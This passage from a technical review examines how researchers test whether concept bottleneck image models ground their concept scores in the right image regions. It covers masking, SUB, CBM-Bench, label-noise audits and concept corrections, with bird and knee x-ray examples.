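A map is more useful when it highlights something that should be irrelevant. If the map for narrowing highlights the lettered marker in the corner of the film, a developer can test whether the predictor relies on the marker by covering it and seeing whether the score falls.

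## Tests that alter the image and watch the concept scores

A researcher can experiment on the concept predictor g by covering the marker on a knee x-ray, running g on the original and altered images, and subtracting one score from the other. Unlike an attribution map, this experiment doesn't depend on a rule for dividing credit among pixels.

Researchers can only take pixels out of a photograph by replacing them, usually with black or a blur, and the replacement may itself change g's concept scores.

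In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph. A standard convolutional network then classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Across many photographs, the network's answers changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of the new answers had little to do with the picture. Blacking out random regions changed the answers about as fast as blacking out the regions that LIME, a popular attribution method, had marked as important.

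Jain and colleagues found two remedies. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a tester can drop patches instead of blacking them out. A convolutional network is less affected by blacked-out patches if its training images also contain them.

Their tests used class predictions, but concept predictors are usually built from the same kinds of network. When a concept score drops after masking, it is therefore unclear whether the hidden content or the mask itself caused the drop, unless a similar mask elsewhere in the image causes a smaller one. A score that hardly changes is easier to interpret, because an odd black patch is more likely to change a score than to keep it the same.

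### Masking a bird's tail

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of such tests. It defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that fully determines the concept. For "red fruit", this region would be the pixels of the fruit. A model respects locality if nothing outside the region affects the concept's score.

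Taken literally, the definition can give the wrong region when concepts are labelled by class. If a bird's head identifies the species, it also determines the label for tail colour, so the head could count as the tail's local region. In practice, the researchers used body-part positions that people had marked, which is also what a user would expect.

They measured locality in three ways:

1. **Perturbation.** Keep the local region fixed and search for the change elsewhere that moves the score most. For concept j, this is the maximum of |g(x′)_j − g(x)_j| over all images x′ that match x inside the region. The paper calls this "locality leakage", but it is not leakage in the sense of extra information in the scores.
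2. **Intervention.** Compare the image with other real images that have the same label for the concept, and record the largest difference in score. Nobody corrects a concept by hand here, despite the name.
3. **Masking.** Black out the concept's own region, then separately black out the regions of other concepts that don't overlap it. The score should change in the first case only.

For the perturbation measure, the researchers made images containing one, two, four or eight objects. Each object was independently a triangle or a square, so the other objects carried no information about its shape. Convolutional networks with three to seven layers all predicted the concepts perfectly. Yet changes outside the local region could move a concept score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. Neither stopping training early nor training on adversarial examples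 solved the problem without hurting accuracy.

This is a very strict test, because the search can produce images unlike any the network will be used on. The seven-layer design did better when tested by masking. Its scores moved by 0.500 when the right object was masked, about the change expected if the network went from certainty to a 50% guess, and by only 0.052 when another object was masked. The network mostly used the right object, although a search could still produce images that it scored wrongly.

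The intervention measure improved when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 for the eight-object images and to 0.14 for both the CUB birds and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with ten kinds of object as the concepts. But a low value doesn't establish grounding. A predictor that recognises the species and outputs that species' list of concepts could give 0.99 to every bird with a "yes" label, and its intervention measure would be close to zero.

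The masking results for real photographs are more informative. In the bird photographs, a mask extended up to 30% of the image width from the centre of a body part but did not cover pixels closer to another part.

| Data | Model | Score change, own region masked | Score change, other regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard concept bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
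| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Scenes | Standard concept bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Scenes | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The probabilistic model represents each concept as a random vector to capture uncertainty. For the birds, masking the relevant part had barely more effect than masking an irrelevant one in every model the researchers tested. In one example, a model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. Filling the masks with average pixel values instead of black gave similar results.

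Saralajew and colleagues later summarised these results as a change in concept accuracy of "at most 3.5 points" for the concept embedding and probabilistic models. That figure comes from the 0.035 in the table, which is an average change in the score rather than in accuracy. A score that falls from 0.90 to 0.865, for example, is still a correct "yes". The standard model's scores changed three times as much, but they did not distinguish the relevant part from the others any better.

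Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models partly because their scores are more stable. I don't think the bird results support this. A tail score should stay stable when the background changes, but if it also stays stable when the tail is removed, it isn't measuring the tail. The evidence for the probabilistic model is stronger on the scenes, where masking the right object had three times the effect of masking another.

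The paper also proves why such predictors can be accurate. Suppose g already knows some concepts perfectly, and s particular values of those concepts are clues to another concept. Each clue is right with probability at least 1 − α and occurs in at least a fraction β of images. Then some predictor can use the clues alone, without looking at the concept itself, and have an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s

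The second term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With five clues that are each right 95% of the time and present in half of all images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. Bird attributes include many such clues, so training on concept labels does little to prevent a predictor from inferring the tail's attributes from the chest.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

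Swapping one attribute for another creates evidence for a different answer, whereas masking removes evidence, and it also avoids black patches. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced. A blue jay might have a yellow crown, for example. The benchmark changes one factor at a time, as *Measuring What Matters* recommends for synthetic tests, so that researchers can trace a failure to its cause.

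When asked for an unfamiliar combination, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator tended to draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures at the same time from the same random noise, one of the yellow-crowned blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts what noise to remove. In the early steps, the method averages the two predictions wherever they are similar, which carries the yellow crown over to the blue jay. It then links the two pictures less closely, and discards the second one at the end.

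The researchers used a separate image-and-text model to check the results and kept the 50 most convincing of 500 pictures for each combination. People then inspected a sample for every attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes that looked wrong too often. In the final set, people judged 98.9% of the new attributes to be correct.

The benchmark has two scores. S+ is how often a model reports the new attribute, and S− is how often it correctly leaves out the old one. Both are necessary, because a model that answers "no" to everything gets 0% on S+ and 100% on S−.

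| Model and training labels | S+ | S− | Same kinds of concept on real CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Concept embedding, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| One network per concept, class-level | 0.39% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Independent, per image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

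Bader and colleagues conclude that the models memorise each species' list of concepts. In their leading example, a model gave the altered blue jay exactly the same list as an ordinary one. Tests on real blue jays don't reveal this memorisation, because class-level labels assign them all the same list. In the altered image, the crown no longer matches that list, while the bird's other features still do.

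The averages fit a weaker version of this claim. A model that always output the original species' attribute list would score 0% on both measures. The independent model still output the old attribute on 48.4% of pictures, but it responded to the change on many others. It may have detected the new crown, or the crown may have made the bird resemble another species, whose list the model then output.

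The researchers also stress that every model's S+ was below 50%, the score expected from a coin toss. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because a model that tends not to predict that an attribute is present will score below 50% even if it has memorised nothing. The model with one network per concept is an extreme case of this. The standard models with class-level labels are better evidence of memorisation, because they often miss the new attribute and also predict the old one.

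The models may have failed partly because the pictures were artificial. The researchers reduced this risk by using only species whose generated pictures a separate bird classifier had identified perfectly, but neither score measures how well the concept models detect concepts in unaltered generated pictures.

Training on labels for each image made the independent model better at dropping the old attribute but worse at finding the new one. Real blue jays have blue crowns however people label them, so training on their photographs still does little to make g separate crown from species.

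The image-and-text networks behind many label-free models have a similar weakness. In a test of six such networks on altered images, each had to choose one attribute from a group such as crown colours. The best network picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The networks picked the old attribute 18–27% of the time, two to three times as often as chance.

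### Tying each score to something visible

If g can use any pixel for any concept, designers can change the model to prevent this or at least make it less likely. Three recent models have different designs intended to do so.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, work with label-free models, which have no human labels to guide them to the right part. Their model learns one prototype, a typical feature vector, for each concept. During training:

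1. CLIP, an image-and-text network, scores how well each patch of the image matches each concept's name, and the model keeps the best few concepts for each patch.
2. The prototypes for those concepts help to classify the image, which trains them to represent recurring local features.
3. A penalty pushes the regions that influence each concept score towards the regions that resemble its prototype.

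The finished model computes its scores from the whole image as before. The penalty encourages locality but doesn't guarantee it.

The researchers blacked out the part of the bird named in each concept and measured how much of the concept's score remained. Two earlier label-free models kept 87% and 90% of their scores, and the new model kept 79%. If the new model had become completely unsure, its scores would have fallen to 0.5, which is about 58% of their usual level. The actual drop was roughly half that large.

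The deletion test had no control mask, so the new model may simply be more sensitive to black boxes. The researchers report that its Grad-CAM maps covered the right part for 72% of bird concepts, compared with 65% and 54% for the earlier models. But the training penalty uses almost the same formula as Grad-CAM, so this result partly checks whether the training worked as intended, and is less independent evidence than the deletion result.

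Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, go further by making the evidence part of the calculation. A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face, and blacks out everything else. The model then compares each part with a stock of prototypes. Every prototype has a picture and a list of concept probabilities, and a part inherits the probabilities of the prototypes it resembles:

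p(concept | part) = Σ q(prototype | part) × p(concept | prototype)

If the model assigns a patch of hair 70% to a prototype with a 0.95 probability of "blond" and 30% to one with a 0.10 probability, the combined probability is 0.665 + 0.03, or about 0.70, so the label predictor receives a "yes".

A user can read the whole table of pictures and concepts and correct any mistakes they find, whereas an ordinary concept detector g has no comparable place to make corrections. The model recomputes each prototype's features from its picture, so a prototype can't store information that its picture lacks. To test whether the table is useful, the researchers trained the model on coloured digits with 30% of the threes and fours mislabelled. Some prototypes then showed one digit and listed another. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concept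 lists raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

According to the paper, masking guarantees that a prediction didn't use the hidden pixels. This is true of the comparison with prototypes, but the segmentation network uses the whole image to outline each part. The outline could therefore carry information from outside the part, and the flatworm experiment shows that convolutional networks do use the shapes of masks.

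The guarantee also does not apply to the bird experiment, where the model treated the whole photograph as one part. The model worked on features from a ResNet18 already trained to predict both species and concepts. With 350 prototypes for 200 species, a prototype could easily stand for a species and its list of concepts, the failure that SUB exposes.

*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the third model, which gives each concept a learned query. The query assigns a weight to every patch feature from CLIP, and the weights sum to 1. The model uses these weights to average the features, and the concept score is the similarity between that average and CLIP's representation of the concept's name. The weights show which features the score draws on, but one of those features describes the whole image, and each patch feature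 contains information from other patches.

The model's training also includes a loss that raises the scores of concepts associated with the image's class. Without this loss, the model classified 98.43% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but GPT-4o judged 9.88% of its top concepts to be relevant to the image. With the loss, accuracy was 98.51% and relevance was 89.64%. However, a model that recognised the class and then gave high scores to concepts associated with it would also have high relevance, and the researchers did not alter any images to rule this out.

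The cost in accuracy is small for all three designs:

| Model | Data | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-aware | Birds | 75.2% | 78.3% for an ordinary network, 73.2% and 76.5% for the two label-free models |
| Prototype-grounded | Faces | 83.0% | 84.0% for a standard concept bottleneck |
| Prototype-grounded | Birds | 63.4% | 63.6% for a standard concept bottleneck |
| Concept-wise attention | Birds | 89.1% | 85.5% for a linear classifier on CLIP features |

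The rows can't be compared because the models start from different networks. On the faces, the prototype-grounded model's concept accuracy was also lower, at 78.5% against 81.3%.

### What a visible match leaves out

In all three designs, a deep network still computes the features that the model compares, so a person looking at two matching patches has to guess why they match.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed how wrong that guess can be. The paper tested ProtoPNet, the network that classifies birds by their resemblance to patches of training photographs. Changing pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach. This match was stronger than the original match to the head, and the network still named the species correctly.

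Such noise is unlikely to be added by accident, but the researchers' other experiment used an ordinary fault in data collection. They saved the photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained the network on the mixture. The network matched compressed test photographs to sensible-looking prototypes. When the researchers substituted the uncompressed versions, which look almost identical to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The compression had contributed to the matches, but the display did not show this.

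The same could happen with knees. If the clinic with the worst cases compressed its films more heavily, a model could match a new film to a prototype partly by its compression, and the doctor would see only two narrowed joints side by side. Restricting the model to the joint wouldn't help, because the compression affects those pixels too. Saralajew and colleagues found that even without such a fault, scores computed from small patches could depend on a bird's head in place of its other parts.

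*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, suggests changing one property of the input, such as its colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. A developer could save the same knee film at several compression levels and check whether the prototype still matches it.

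## Audits of models on the standard image benchmarks

Most of the studies so far ran one or two tests on a model, so it is hard to tell whether a model that fails one test would pass another. Two audits from late 2026 ran several tests on each model. In October, Saralajew and colleagues examined models trained on the CUB bird dataset. In November, Alshami and colleagues published CBM-Bench, a set of measures they applied to six designs on three datasets.

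### Noise in the bird labels

The October audit begins with the mismatch between the class-level labels and the crowdworkers' marks for individual photographs, which agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Bader and colleagues counted separately and got 82.5%.

Unsure workers don't explain much of the mismatch. Each worker also rated their certainty about a mark, from "not visible" to "definitely". When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the most certain marks, they lost 45% of the pairs, and agreement rose only to about 84%. They found three causes:

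- The part is often hidden or too small to see, but the class-level label still says "present".
- The majority vote erases variation within a species, such as differences between the sexes.
- Workers make mistakes. One marked body and tail concepts for a photograph that showed only the bird's head.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues acknowledged that parts of a bird can be hidden and that birds of the same class can differ by sex and age, but they judged that the class-level labels were mostly true.

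Most of the 82% overall agreement is agreement that a concept is absent, because "absent" labels are far more common than "present" ones. For 17 attributes, Bader and colleagues looked only at photographs with the class-level label "present". The worker who had seen the photograph agreed with that label 57.5% of the time.

Researchers still use these labels, partly because doing so makes the concept set complete. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) gives this reason for adopting them. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 112 class-level concepts.

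### Looking up a species' concepts

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well a model could identify birds from concepts alone. They trained three kinds of classifier on the workers' marks for each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, and published concept bottleneck models often exceed 70%.

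The researchers treat 37.5% as the middle of a range with unclear limits, not as a ceiling. The marks contain errors, and they record only yes or no, while a photograph can show how yellow a belly is. A model well above that range may have detected more than the workers recorded, or it may have used something other than the concepts.

The same test wouldn't work with class-level labels, because each species has a unique list of concepts and a classifier could memorise the 200 lists. A concept predictor g can use these lists in reverse, by identifying the species and inferring its concepts. If a photograph shows only a crow's head, g can recognise the crow and output its usual concepts, including "black wings" and "black tail", all of which match the class-level labels. The label predictor f then answers "crow", and the explanation given to the user cites wings and a tail that aren't in the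 picture.

To do this, the network only needs features that distinguish the species, because the species determines every concept label. It doesn't need to store an actual table.

In the audit, the researchers also checked how closely a model's output resembles a species' list. They rounded the scores of a concept embedding model, which shows the user one probability per concept but passes a vector for each concept to f. On average, the rounded scores differed from the nearest species' list in 3.9 of 112 places, and the nearest list belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time.

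The model's output differed from the correct species' list in about 6 places, compared with about 20 for the workers' marks. Some of those 20 are errors, but a model that reported only what each photograph showed would be unlikely to differ from the list in as few as 6 places.

### Accuracy that the visible scores don't support

If f uses only the concept scores, another classifier should be able to recover its answers from those scores. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on a concept embedding model and a jointly trained standard model. They trained both on each kind of label, then fitted linear classifiers, or probes, to predict the species from the models' outputs. The table shows species accuracy.

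| Model and labels | Model's own answer | Probe on continuous scores | Probe on yes-or-no values | Probe on hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Concept embedding, per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Standard, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Standard, per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

The concept embedding model's accuracy exceeds what its visible scores support by 7.2 percentage points with class-level labels and 15.3 with per-image labels. A probe on its vectors recovers nearly all of the difference or more, so the information missing from the scores is in the vectors, where the user can't see it.

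The standard model also has a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels, even though its f receives only the scores. As the researchers suggest, that gap probably arises because the probe and f learned in different ways. A few points of the concept embedding model's gap could have the same cause. Comparing that model's two continuous probes avoids this problem, and they still differ by 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 with per-image labels.

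In the last row of the table, the standard model trained on per-image labels has almost no gap, but its yes-or-no values give 52.1% accuracy, well above the 37.5% from the workers' marks. Rounding therefore doesn't reduce the scores to what the workers recorded.

The models trained on per-image labels matched those labels on about 80% of pairs, but they matched the class-level labels, which weren't used to train them, on about 84%. The networks could be averaging out the errors of many workers, which would move their predictions towards the majority vote. They could also be recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, so per-image training labels alone don't guarantee that a model's concept predictions are based on what is visible in the image.

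### Shrinking what each score can see

To find out how species information gets into the scores, the researchers built a model whose parts they could change separately. At every location in the image, the model computes one feature vector z for each concept and compares it with a learned vector p for that concept. The score is the best match anywhere in the image:

score = max over locations of cos(z, p)

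The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the vectors' directions. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the model only on class-level concept labels, froze it, and measured how well a linear probe could identify the species from the scores.

One audit compared an ordinary ResNet50, whose features can draw on most or all of the image, with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square of pixels. A 33 × 33 square covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image.

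| What each feature can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Going from the whole image to a 33 × 33 pixel square lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Most of the drop in species accuracy therefore seems to come from losing wider context that hardly affects the concept scores. Results for smaller squares are harder to interpret because these squares also hide real evidence, such as the shape of a wing, which nobody could recognise from 9 × 9 pixels.

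Joint training restored some of the species information. With 33 × 33 squares, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, because training on errors in the species prediction shifted the concept scores towards identifying the species and away from detecting the concepts.

The audit also examined the length of the feature vectors. In many standard models, a concept score is

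|w| × |g| × cos θ

where g here is the image's feature vector, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. A long feature vector can make many scores extreme at once. In a separate standard model, the two lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 left concept accuracy almost unchanged (82.8% before and 81.6% after) but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%.

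That model was much less accurate than the standard models in the probe test, so the result may not apply to more accurate ones. Length also isn't necessary for carrying species information, since the ResNet50 version in the table used only cosines and its scores still supported 72% accuracy.

The researchers didn't test every combination of design choices, and replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet changes more than the size of the visible area. The experiment supports the claim that wide context matters a great deal, but it doesn't show exactly how much each cause contributes to the extra accuracy.

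### The head as a substitute for the tail

In the version with 33 × 33 squares, each score comes from one square, so a researcher can look up that square without an attribution method. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the centre of the square lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept. They counted only cases in which the part was visible and the model had correctly reported the concept.

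| Body part named in the concept | Class-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the rest of the bird. The head is very useful for telling species apart, which is all that class-level labels require. With per-image labels, the same architecture used the body and wings much more often.

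Neither version found tails or legs reliably. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so random positions would have scored about as high as the best figure in the last two rows.

A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. With class-level labels, the chosen square was closer to the correct part than to the other part 51.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. With better, per-image labels, this rose only to 56.9%.

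The version that relied on heads had a concept accuracy of 90.4% against its class-level labels, and the version that relied on better image regions had 74.8% against its noisier per-image labels. A developer who chose between them by concept accuracy would pick the one with worse grounding.

### Blurring the evidence

In the final test of this audit, the researchers blurred the part named in a concept and measured how far the score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random regions and unrelated body parts. Both models had learned from class-level labels.

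| What the researchers blurred | Fall in score, 33 × 33 model | Fall in score, concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| The named part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| A random region | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |

The two models' raw numbers aren't comparable, so the thirteenfold difference in the first row doesn't mean that one model is thirteen times as sensitive as the other. The first model's scores are cosines from −1 to 1, and the second model's are probabilities from 0 to 1. The models also differ in their networks, their image cropping and the cases the researchers tested. A probability near 1 barely changes even when the underlying evidence weakens. If a logit falls from 6 to 4, for example, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982.

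Comparisons within each column are safer. For the 33 × 33 model, blurring the named part had about five times the effect of blurring a random region, so its scores respond to local evidence. But the effect was much larger for head concepts (0.755) than for other concepts (0.135), which fits the finding about heads.

For the concept embedding model, blurring the named part had almost the same effect as blurring an unrelated part. The earlier masking test by Raman and colleagues gave nearly identical figures for this design.

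Blurring the named part also changed the concept embedding model's species answer in 19.4% of cases, even though the visible scores barely changed. A user who saw only the scores couldn't tell why the answer had changed. The audit doesn't give the corresponding rate for random blurs, so some of these changes may have been caused by the blur itself.

### Six designs under one set of measures

CBM-Bench covers more designs, each in less detail. Alshami and colleagues trained three soft models (standard, concept embedding and minimal) and three hard ones (one autoregressive and two stochastic), all built on ResNet50.

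*Measuring What Matters* notes that very few real-world datasets include concept labels, and CBM-Bench also needs outlines of the relevant image regions. The researchers used the CUB bird dataset, PartImageNet, and 4,737 photographs from Pascal-Part that each contain one annotated object. Pascal-Part has 89 part concepts for 20 classes. None of the datasets is medical, so the results may not carry over to x-rays.

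Leakage was measured with the concept-to-label score described earlier. The hard models leaked almost nothing on any dataset. The soft models leaked more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where many classes share the same parts.

The hard models were less accurate on those two datasets. On PartImageNet they reached 9–10%, close to the 12% or so achievable from the true concepts, so they were using most of the information in the part names. On Pascal-Part, the hard models reached 52–70%, the soft ones 80–83% and an ordinary network 89%.

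Low leakage is less reassuring on the bird images, because a hard model that outputs each species' list of concepts has a leakage score of zero no matter how badly those concepts are grounded.

### One predictor for each concept

Purity is a new measure in CBM-Bench. It checks whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. The first step computes the variation of information between a true concept c and a predicted concept ĉ, which is the uncertainty that remains about each when the other is known:

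VI = H(c | ĉ) + H(ĉ | c)

The second step turns this distance into an agreement score, 1 / (1 + VI), which is 1 for a perfect match. Purity is the best agreement score minus the second best, averaged over all true concepts.

Suppose a bird model perfectly predicts two independent concepts, each present in half of the images. Each true concept has an agreement of 1 with its own prediction. Its VI with the other concept's prediction is 2 bits, which gives an agreement of 1/3 and a purity of 0.67. If the two concepts instead have the same value in 90% of images, as "yellow crown" and "yellow primary colour" might, the agreement with the other prediction rises to 0.52 and purity falls to 0.48, although the model still makes no mistakes.

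Purity therefore depends on the dataset as well as the model, so comparisons between models are safest on the same data. Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. The format of the scores may partly explain this, since a soft score that varies among images with the same label has a higher VI even if the variation is random.

Purity also doesn't measure whether each output matches the concept it is named for, or whether the model detects that concept in the right part of the image. A model would keep the same purity if it swapped its crown and colour outputs or inferred both from the bird's head.

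### Inserted attributes and deleted concepts

The audit also tested the six bird models on SUB, the set of generated bird images with one attribute replaced. The models detected the inserted attribute in 28–34% of images and still reported the removed one in 39–50%. Every model reported the removed attribute more often than the inserted one, which is stronger evidence of poor grounding than a detection rate below 50% alone.

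The exact figures depend on training, so one study's score is a poor basis for ranking designs. The minimal model's detection rate had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three random starts. The concept embedding model detected 33% of inserted attributes here and 46% in the original study by Bader and colleagues, where it was also much better at not reporting attributes that had been removed.

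Another test deleted concepts one at a time, starting with those that had the largest effect on the correct answer, and averaged the model's accuracy over the deletions. For the birds, this average was 0.07–0.11 for five of the designs and 0.47 for the concept embedding model. This model could still name many species without its most useful concepts, which suggests that it had spread information about the species across many vectors. Probes in the October audit led to a similar conclusion.

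### The pointing game

For spatial grounding, CBM-Bench uses the energy pointing game. It takes an attribution map for one concept and computes what share of the positive credit falls inside the region that people have marked:

pointing score = positive credit inside the region / all positive credit

Alshami and colleagues computed this share with three attribution methods. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM work as described earlier, and Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. These are the scores for the birds:

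| Model | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Concept embedding | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Minimal | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Autoregressive | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Stochastic, covariance differs by image | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Stochastic, one covariance for all images | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The standard model's rise from 0.28 to 0.65 is much larger than the difference between any two models under a single method. The order of the models also changes with the method, and the minimal model comes last under the first two but ties for first under the third. For the birds, the ranking by Input × Gradient had almost no correlation with either of the other two rankings (−0.03).

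Guided Grad-CAM failed the sanity checks described earlier, so its high scores call for particular caution. A bird usually has more sharp edges than a blurred background, so a map that mostly traces edges would score well here.

The mask statistics that the paper gives for CUB describe outlines of whole birds, not of body parts. If the pointing game used those outlines, its scores for CUB would show only whether the attribution fell on the bird. A model that detected the tail colour by looking at the head would get a perfect score.

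A pointing score also needs a baseline, because a map that spreads credit evenly gets a score equal to the region's share of the image. Whole birds cover about 12% of a CUB image on average, so even a score of 0.28 is above this baseline. Pascal-Part regions cover about 5.4% of the image on average, and the Grad-CAM scores there were 0.056–0.074, hardly better than the baseline. PartImageNet is in between, with regions averaging about 7% of the image and Grad-CAM scores of 0.11–0.17.

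### A single number for risk

Alshami and colleagues combine three of their measures into one score, meant to indicate how risky it is to rely on corrections of a model's concepts:

risk = leakage + (1 − pointing score) + (1 − purity)

Hard models generally had lower risk but also lower accuracy than soft models. The researchers call the score a heuristic and give the three terms equal weight because each runs from 0 to 1. They suggest that users could set other weights in advance to suit an application.

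The terms have equal ranges, but no experiment shows that a 0.1 increase in leakage does as much harm as a 0.1 decrease in purity. The score also has the weaknesses of its terms. Switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM lowers the standard bird model's risk by 0.37 without changing the model. On PartImageNet, a hard model can have low risk and still be wrong nine times out of ten.

Neither audit measured how correcting concepts changed the models' answers, so it is unknown whether models with a lower risk score respond better to corrections.

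## Experiments that correct the predicted concepts

A person who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it, and the model then recomputes its answer. If the corrections improve the answers, the label predictor f must respond to concept values in roughly the right way. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls corrections an operational test of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. In the experiments below, a program supplies the corrections instead of a person, usually by copying them from the dataset's labels.

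### Overwriting a score

A correction has four steps:

1. The concept predictor g computes all the concept scores from the image.
2. The program picks one or more concepts and looks up their true values.
3. It writes those values into f's input and leaves the rest of the input alone.
4. f recomputes the answer.

What the program writes in step 3 depends on what f reads.

| What f reads | How to enter "present" | What still comes from the image |
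|---|---|---|
| A probability | Set it to 1 | Nothing for this concept |
| A logit | Set it to a high value | Nothing for this concept |
| A mixture of two vectors (concept embedding) | Use the pure "present" vector | Everything in that vector |
| One random vector (probabilistic) | Swap in a learned "present" vector, the same for every image | Nothing for this concept |
| Scores plus unnamed units (hybrid) | Set the concept's score to 1 | The unnamed units |

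Logits are hard to correct because no value naturally means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits over the training images for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent", while Espinosa Zarlenga used +5 and −5. The percentile rule may work badly for rare concepts. The rarest bird concepts apply to about 5% of images, so their 95th percentile lies near the border between images with the concept and images without it.

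A correction changes the model's score for a concept without changing the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which they suppose is a strong sign of arthritis but not a cause. Making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis, but correcting the model's swelling score could still make its predicted arthritis grade more accurate. A correction that improves the prediction is therefore not evidence that the concept causes the outcome.

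*Measuring What Matters* distinguishes corrections of this kind from edits to the image itself, such as drawing dots onto a picture of skin until the detector registers them. Editing the image tests g and f together, while overwriting a concept's score bypasses g for that concept.

### Knees and birds

For the knees, Koh and colleagues corrected each concept separately on validation data and ranked the ten concepts by how much this improved the predicted grade. They corrected the concepts in this order for every test x-ray. Correcting two concepts lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related concepts together, because a person who looks at a wing can answer every question about its colour. They chose these groups in random order.

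| Training | Knees | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Lowest error after correcting all ten concepts | Largest gain |
| Sequential | Clear gain, but a higher final error | Smaller gain |
| Joint | Clear gain with λ = 1, slightly worse answers with λ = 0.01 | No gain with λ = 0.01 |

The independent models were slightly worse than the sequential and joint ones on uncorrected knees. But their f was trained on true concept values, which are what a correction supplies, whereas an f trained on g's scores did not receive true values in training.

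The joint bird model did benefit from corrections when the researchers gave f probabilities instead of logits, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. On the knee task, corrections helped a three-layer f more than a linear one, even though the two had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. It suggests that choosing a linear f because it is easy to read can make corrections less helpful.

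The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues say, because the corrections come from class-level labels. Each correction therefore gives f another piece of the species' code. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting every concept reduced the species error to zero.

Shin and colleagues also found that a realistic correction can increase the error. Koh's procedure set the concepts for any hidden part of the bird to "absent". They applied this rule to photographs whose concepts the model had already predicted perfectly, where corrections should change nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level. Every black tern in the training data has the label "black wings", so when a tern's wings are hidden and this concept is set to "absent", f receives values that resemble those of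 another species.

A similar problem arises with the minority of black terns that have white underparts. A correction helps the model identify such a bird only if it changes the underparts to black, their color on most black terns. A correction that matches the photograph can make the model's answer worse.

### Choosing what to correct

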